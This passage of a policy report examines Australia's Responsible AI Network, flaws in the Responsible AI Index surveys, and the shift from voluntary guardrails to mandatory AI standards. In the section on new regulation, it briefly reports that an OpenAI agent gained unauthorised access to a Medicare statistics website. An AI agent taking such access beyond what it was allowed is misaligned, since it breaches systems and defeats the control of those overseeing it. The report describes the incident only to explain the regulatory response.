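The 58-point gap in the older edition and the 35-point gap in the newer one are not comparable, so they don't show that the gap narrowed. The older figure averages agreement with eight general statements, whereas the newer one compares a high rating in a single area with a single practice. The 2024 edition has a gap more like the older one, 78% against 29%, but Fifth Quadrant had changed several of the actions by then.

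### What it means to have a standard "in place"

In the 2025 survey, 94% of organisations said they had at least one AI standard or guideline in place. The AI Ethics Principles were the most common (46%), followed by organisations' own guidelines (43%). Fewer named ISO/IEC 42001 (36%) or the Voluntary AI Safety Standard (33%).

Taken literally, 36% would be about 150 of the 418 organisations. Very few of them can have held a certificate, because certification had barely begun in Australia when the survey closed. Probably few had done the work without seeking one either, since an anecdotal estimate a year earlier was that only a low single-digit percentage of businesses were preparing. The survey question did not define "in place", so some respondents may have meant a working management system, and others that a colleague had consulted the document.

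The combined figure of 94% is an even looser measure, since a one-page staff policy counts as much as an international standard. Even in the Emerging band, where organisations averaged four or five practices, 81% said they had a standard or guideline. Fifth Quadrant argues that standards create "strategic clarity", on the grounds that 95% of organisations with them had an AI strategy, compared with 83% of those without, a group of only 26.

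### The self-assessment tool

Along with the 2025 edition, Fifth Quadrant (2025) released an online version of the questionnaire, which the centre also sponsored. Any organisation can use it to get a score, compare itself with others and receive tailored advice. According to IAG, the first edition, in 2021, came with a similar tool.

Nearly 250 organisations have completed the new tool, averaging 44. This is close to the survey's 43, but the two groups were rather different. The tool's users had chosen to take the test, and their scores were far more spread out: 31% were Emerging and 21% Leading, against 17% and 12% in the survey. They were also more likely to have engaged their leadership on responsible AI (53% against 28%), but averaged lower on fairness (7 out of 20 against 9). Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* is therefore too generous in taking the similar averages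 as a sign that 44 fairly reflects the national picture.

The tool's users rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, lower than the 7.4 that survey respondents gave their capability to build a responsible system. The weakest points were safeguards for systems already in use. Only 20% had robust processes to detect unintended consequences and "model drift", a decline in a model's performance as conditions change. The article also promotes Fifth Quadrant's own help with responsible AI, so the firm has a commercial interest in showing that organisations need it.

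### Small and medium businesses

The centre surveys smaller firms separately through the SME AI Pulse, which Fifth Quadrant runs for it each month. Each round covers at least 400 owners and decision-makers in small and medium enterprises, including businesses that don't use AI. The answers are weighted by industry, state and business size, and the results appear on the centre's public dashboard, the *AI adoption tracker*.

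*AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) found that 44% of these businesses reported some use of AI in February 2026. The figure for the quarter starting in December was 43%, down from 45% in the previous quarter. Among the businesses that did not use AI, around 65% distrusted its decisions or wanted to keep people in control, and 54% saw no relevance to their work. Guidance on responsible AI might ease the distrust, but it offers little to businesses that see no use for the technology.

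About half of the businesses that used AI checked its output before it affected customers. Fewer told customers about the AI or gave them a formal way to raise concerns. Saadeldin describes this as a gap between internal safeguards and accountability to outsiders.

Official statistics give a much lower figure for adoption. The Australian Bureau of Statistics surveyed nearly 7,000 businesses for *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* and found that around 12% of businesses used AI in that financial year. The share was about 11% among small and micro businesses, 22% among medium-sized ones and 35% among large ones. By contrast, the bank NAB found in *Beyond the Hype* (2026) that around 40% of small and medium businesses were actively using AI.

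The Pulse figures are a few months more recent than the bureau's, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference. The surveys may differ in what they count as using AI or in which businesses they reach. The bureau's larger survey is the safer source for the share of all businesses that use AI. The Pulse is more useful for tracking monthly changes and for the reasons firms give.

### Self-reports, missing firms and business benefits

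Nobody checked the answers to the Index. Respondents help to run the AI strategies they described, which gives them a reason to answer favourably, and a practice counts in full however well the organisation carries it out. The figure for the most common practice, which includes documenting a model's architecture and training, is a little doubtful because 49% said they did this but only 34% of organisations developed AI internally. Some of the others commission custom systems, but some may have counted documentation from a vendor.

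The Index also leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees, including many of the small businesses that the network was supposed to help. Organisations with at least 1,000 employees made up 26% of the sample and those with 20 to 99 made up 23%, although the smaller firms are far more numerous in the economy. Fifth Quadrant describes no weighting to correct for this. Since smaller organisations scored lower, a sample that matched the economy would probably have averaged closer to 40 than to 43.

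Organisations with higher scores reported better results from AI. In the Leading band, 60% said AI had fully achieved an improvement in customer experience, compared with 16% in the Emerging band. This is weak evidence that responsible practices improve results. Leading organisations tend to be larger and to have used AI for longer, and they use about six AI technologies on average, compared with two in the Emerging band. The same person reported both the practices and the results, so an optimistic respondent would rate both more highly. The pattern is also uneven. On revenue, profit or cash flow, 25% of Emerging organisations reported full success, compared with 16% of Developing organisations, which had over twice as many practices in place.

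None of these surveys compares members of the Responsible AI Network with other companies, and no such comparison appears to exist elsewhere. The nearest thing to a claim of influence is in the 2024 edition, where 67% of respondents had heard of the AI Ethics Principles. Fifth Quadrant took this as a sign that the Industry Department's promotion was having a "significant impact", but gave no earlier figure for comparison. The centre had found little awareness on its 2022 tour, but among a different kind of group. To detect an effect of the network, Fifth Quadrant could ask respondents whether and when their organisation joined, then compare the scores of members and similar non-members over several editions.

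## The move to the Industry Department and the network's place in AI policy

While Fifth Quadrant was surveying companies, the government was changing both the organisation that ran the network and the guidance the network passed on. After the National AI Centre left CSIRO in July 2024, the government proposed binding rules for risky uses of AI, dropped them for voluntary guidance, and then promised binding rules for a different set of companies.

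### From CSIRO to the department

The government decided on the move in its May 2024 budget. It set aside $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" centre and a new AI advisory body, both inside the department, according to iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI*. The centre's share of that sum is unclear. The budget also provided $15.7 million over two years for policy work, including reviews of health, consumer and copyright law. The transfer took effect on 1 July, and CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved* directed readers to the department's website for the centre's latest material.

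Stela Solar left in mid-November 2024. *Gig guide* reported her departure and said the centre still convened the network. Lee Hickin took over as director in early 2025. Like Solar, he came from Microsoft, where he had been chief technology officer in Australia for five years. iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO* reported that Hickin would oversee the centre's development of AI policy as well as its work with small businesses.

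The transfer mainly affected policy. CSIRO is a research agency, whereas the Industry Department runs consultations on AI law and drafts proposals for ministers. The department also coordinated the Australian Government's (2026) reply to a Senate inquiry on AI. The centre's advice is now the government's own, which gives it more authority but also means it can change whenever the minister's policy does. The move also left partners that want stricter laws, such as the Human Technology Institute, in a program run by the department they need to persuade.

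The government never formed the advisory body. It was meant to give independent advice from civil society, industry and academia, building on a temporary AI Expert Group that the government had set up in early 2024. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported in December that the department had told the Senate it would not make the appointments. A spokesperson for Tim Ayres, by then the industry minister, said that "a more dynamic and responsible approach" had superseded the plan. The department would rely on targeted consultations and a new AI Safety Institute, which has technical staff but no standing panel of outsiders.

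Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, called the decision a "kick in the teeth" for business. Civil society lost more, because unions and consumer groups, unlike industry associations, did not already have a place in the network. Startup Daily did not report what happened to the body's share of the money.

### Where the Voluntary AI Safety Standard came from

The government began its main consultation on AI rules in 2023 with the discussion paper *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. It received over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals, and another 345 people attended virtual town halls. In its interim response of January 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources concluded that existing regulation did not fully address the risks. Husic said in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* that the government would concentrate on high-risk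 settings.

The government also wanted better practice in the meantime. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* lists developing a voluntary safety standard, in close consultation with industry, as an immediate action from the interim response. The job went to the National AI Centre, which was still part of CSIRO.

The centre published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on 5 September 2024, about nine weeks after the transfer, so it had probably done much of the work at CSIRO. The standard consists of ten "guardrails", given here in shortened form from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*:

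1. Set up and publish a process that makes people accountable for AI.
2. Identify and reduce risks.
3. Protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data.
4. Test systems before use and monitor them afterwards.
5. Enable human control or intervention.
6. Tell people when they are dealing with AI, its decisions or its content.
7. Give people affected by a system a way to challenge it.
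8. Share information with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
10. Engage stakeholders and evaluate their needs.

An organisation has to follow all ten guardrails to adopt the standard fully. The first version was mainly for companies that use AI built by others, and it included advice on what to ask of suppliers.

At the same time, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) explains that the first nine voluntary guardrails closely follow the proposed mandatory ones. The tenth voluntary guardrail covers stakeholder engagement, while the tenth mandatory one covered conformity assessments, which are checks that demonstrate and certify a company's compliance. A company could therefore use the voluntary standard to prepare for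 the law. The government offered three ways to make the guardrails binding: add them to existing regulation, pass a framework law to adapt that regulation, or pass a single AI Act.

Solar said at the network's launch that it might eventually develop a voluntary code. The 2024 standard resembles one, but the government commissioned it after a public consultation and designed it to match regulation that ministers were planning. According to How, Husic credited Solar's team at the centre with developing the standard. Neither Husic nor the department described the network as its author. Companies also don't sign the standard, whereas a voluntary code usually has signatories who can be held to it.

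The Gradient Institute, one of the network's partners, reported in *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* that it had contributed expertise to both documents. Its chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, was a member of the temporary AI Expert Group, which the government consulted on the mandatory guardrails. Other partners may have taken part in the consultation with industry, but the clearest evidence of their involvement is the Governance Institute's white paper, which appeared after the two documents were published.

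### Human oversight in the old and new guidance

The standard was the government's main advice for just over a year. On 21 October 2025 the centre published its Guidance for AI Adoption, which replaced the standard's ten guardrails with six practices. The practices cover accountability, understanding impacts, managing risks, sharing information, testing and monitoring, and human control. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the guidance as "updated and simplified" and says it "evolves" the standard.

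The Department of Industry, Science and Resources stated in a later notice that the standard is "no longer in use" and that the centre's Essential AI Practices have replaced it. These appear to be the same six practices under a new name.

The substance changed little, as human oversight shows. Guardrail 5 recommended that companies enable human control or intervention so that people could meaningfully oversee a system. The department notes that guardrails can apply both to a whole organisation and to each system it uses, so the invented lender from the Gradient Institute example could adopt this one at both levels.

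Across the organisation, the lender would decide who may overrule an AI system and make sure they had the knowledge and time to do it. For the loan system, it would decide which applications a person must review, what information the reviewer sees, and how staff can stop the system if it starts refusing people wrongly. If a vendor supplied the system, the contract would need to give the lender those controls. Review by an employee who saw only a score and confirmed hundreds of refusals a day would hardly be meaningful human oversight.

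The newer guidance shortens this to maintaining human control. The lender would still have to do nearly all the same things, because the department had already presented the guardrails as ongoing activities rather than a one-off exercise. Neither version specifies what share of refusals a person should review.

The bigger change is in how the guidance is presented. It comes with AI policy templates that companies can edit, and the centre simplified its resources with business.gov.au, the government's website for businesses, so that even very small organisations could use them. This suits the network's intended audience better than a ten-part standard. The government attributes the guidance to the centre, and it is unclear how much the network's partners contributed.

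### The National AI Plan and AI.gov.au

On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan and chose to rely on existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, online safety and work. Startup Daily reported that the government had decided not to adopt the guardrails it had proposed for high-risk uses 15 months earlier.

The plan did provide for the AI Safety Institute, which has $29.8 million over four years to test advanced AI models and help ministers and regulators find gaps in the law. The government says the institute will not be a regulator. With the mandatory guardrails gone, guidance that the National AI Centre had begun as preparation for regulation became the government's main AI-specific instruction to ordinary companies.

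The network is rarely mentioned in this period. When the government described the centre's work in April 2026, it listed the Guidance for AI Adoption, a guide to labelling AI-generated content, a project with the non-profit Infoxchange and the upcoming AI.gov.au website, but not the network. The website opened in May. According to LabOnline's *AI.gov.au launches to help safe and responsible AI use* (2026), it helps organisations work out where AI could be useful, plan for its risks and support their staff. Its first release was for smaller businesses and not-for-profits. The centre had planned much the same role for the network in 2022.

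### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

One of the network's partners, the Human Technology Institute, has advocated binding rules. It welcomed the government's interim response of January 2024 for recognising that existing laws were inadequate. According to UTS's *HTI welcomes the Govt's interim response to AI consultation*, the institute argued that everyone stands to benefit from AI, but only with clear regulatory safeguards. In the Senate, the independent David Pocock warned of "huge, huge potential downsides to letting AI rip" and accused ministers of repeating industry's lines. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Sydney, called for "enforceable requirements, clear responsibility and consequences when systems fail" in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

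The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, however, recommended against mandatory guardrails in its interim report of August 2025. It favoured existing laws that apply to any technology because it was concerned that new rules would discourage innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). Ayres denied that the government's approach was light-touch, saying that existing laws already covered harms from AI and that regulators were responsible for enforcing them in their own sectors. A Treasury review gave this position some support, finding that consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for any others and identifying only minor points to clarify, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

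Ayres is right that using AI doesn't exempt a company from the law. If the invented lender unlawfully discriminates against women, it is liable whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. But a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before complaining, and then find evidence of it. The mandatory guardrails would have required testing and record-keeping in advance, which could have prevented some harm and made the rest easier to prove. Treasury's finding about consumer protection doesn't address this problem.

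The commission's worry about cost is reasonable too, because every company under such rules would pay for checks, including those that would never have caused harm. Supporters can reply that the proposal covered only high-risk AI, but that reply depends heavily on how "high risk" is defined, since a broad definition could have covered many ordinary businesses.

There is little evidence on whether voluntary guidance is enough. The Responsible AI Index barely changed between 2024 and 2025, which is discouraging, but the Voluntary AI Safety Standard was only seven months old when the 2025 survey began. Nobody has shown whether the standard worked before the government replaced it.

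### The Office of AI and the Australian Standards for AI

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI to design them. White & Case described this as a reversal of the earlier move away from regulation. The office belongs to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), so the most important new rules came under a different department two years after the centre had moved into the Industry Department, which then led on AI policy. PM&C's *Office of AI* describes the office as working closely with the Industry Department.

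The first standards are mostly about infrastructure. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton proposed that large data centres should have to:

- underwrite their own new power supply
- pay the full cost of connecting to the grid
- cut their power use when the grid needs it
- use water as efficiently as possible.

They also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. They expected to legislate the standards in early 2027.

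In September 2026, PM&C's consultation paper *Getting it right* set out requirements for large data centres and conditions for companies that train AI in Australia. Neely writes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026) that the data centre rules would start at 30 megawatts.

The government then widened the plan in response to a security breach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that OpenAI told the government three months later, in an email to a generic public inbox. The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

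On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six obligations for companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies will have to keep security controls in place throughout development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. The government plans to put these obligations in the same legislation as the data centre rules, and the regulator will be able to impose heavy penalties.

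Hardly any of this applies directly to the businesses the network serves. A retailer with an AI chatbot does not run a 30-megawatt data centre or train frontier models. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that companies that only use AI are not the main target but are still subject to consumer, privacy and workplace safety law. They might benefit indirectly if the models they buy are tested by outsiders.

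The scope could still grow, since the government has not published a bill. After the July speech, the law firm Baker McKenzie expected the standards to guide the responsible use of AI as well. Under current plans, though, the new rules do not restore the 2024 proposal, whose mandatory guardrails would have covered companies that used AI in high-risk settings, possibly including the lender. Besides the general law, the lender would now have only voluntary guidance on how to test its loan model or oversee its decisions.

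A narrower duty will apply to some ordinary businesses sooner. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Neely points out that having a person review the output does not remove this duty. The lender would therefore have to disclose its loan system even if it followed the advice on human oversight. The duty will not apply to most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less, because the Act exempts them.

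In late November a parliamentary committee on AI made more than 40 recommendations, which the government has yet to answer. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee found small and medium businesses wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and capacity. The committee recommended practical help and awareness campaigns for these businesses, and earlier consultation between employers and workers before workplaces introduce new AI tools.
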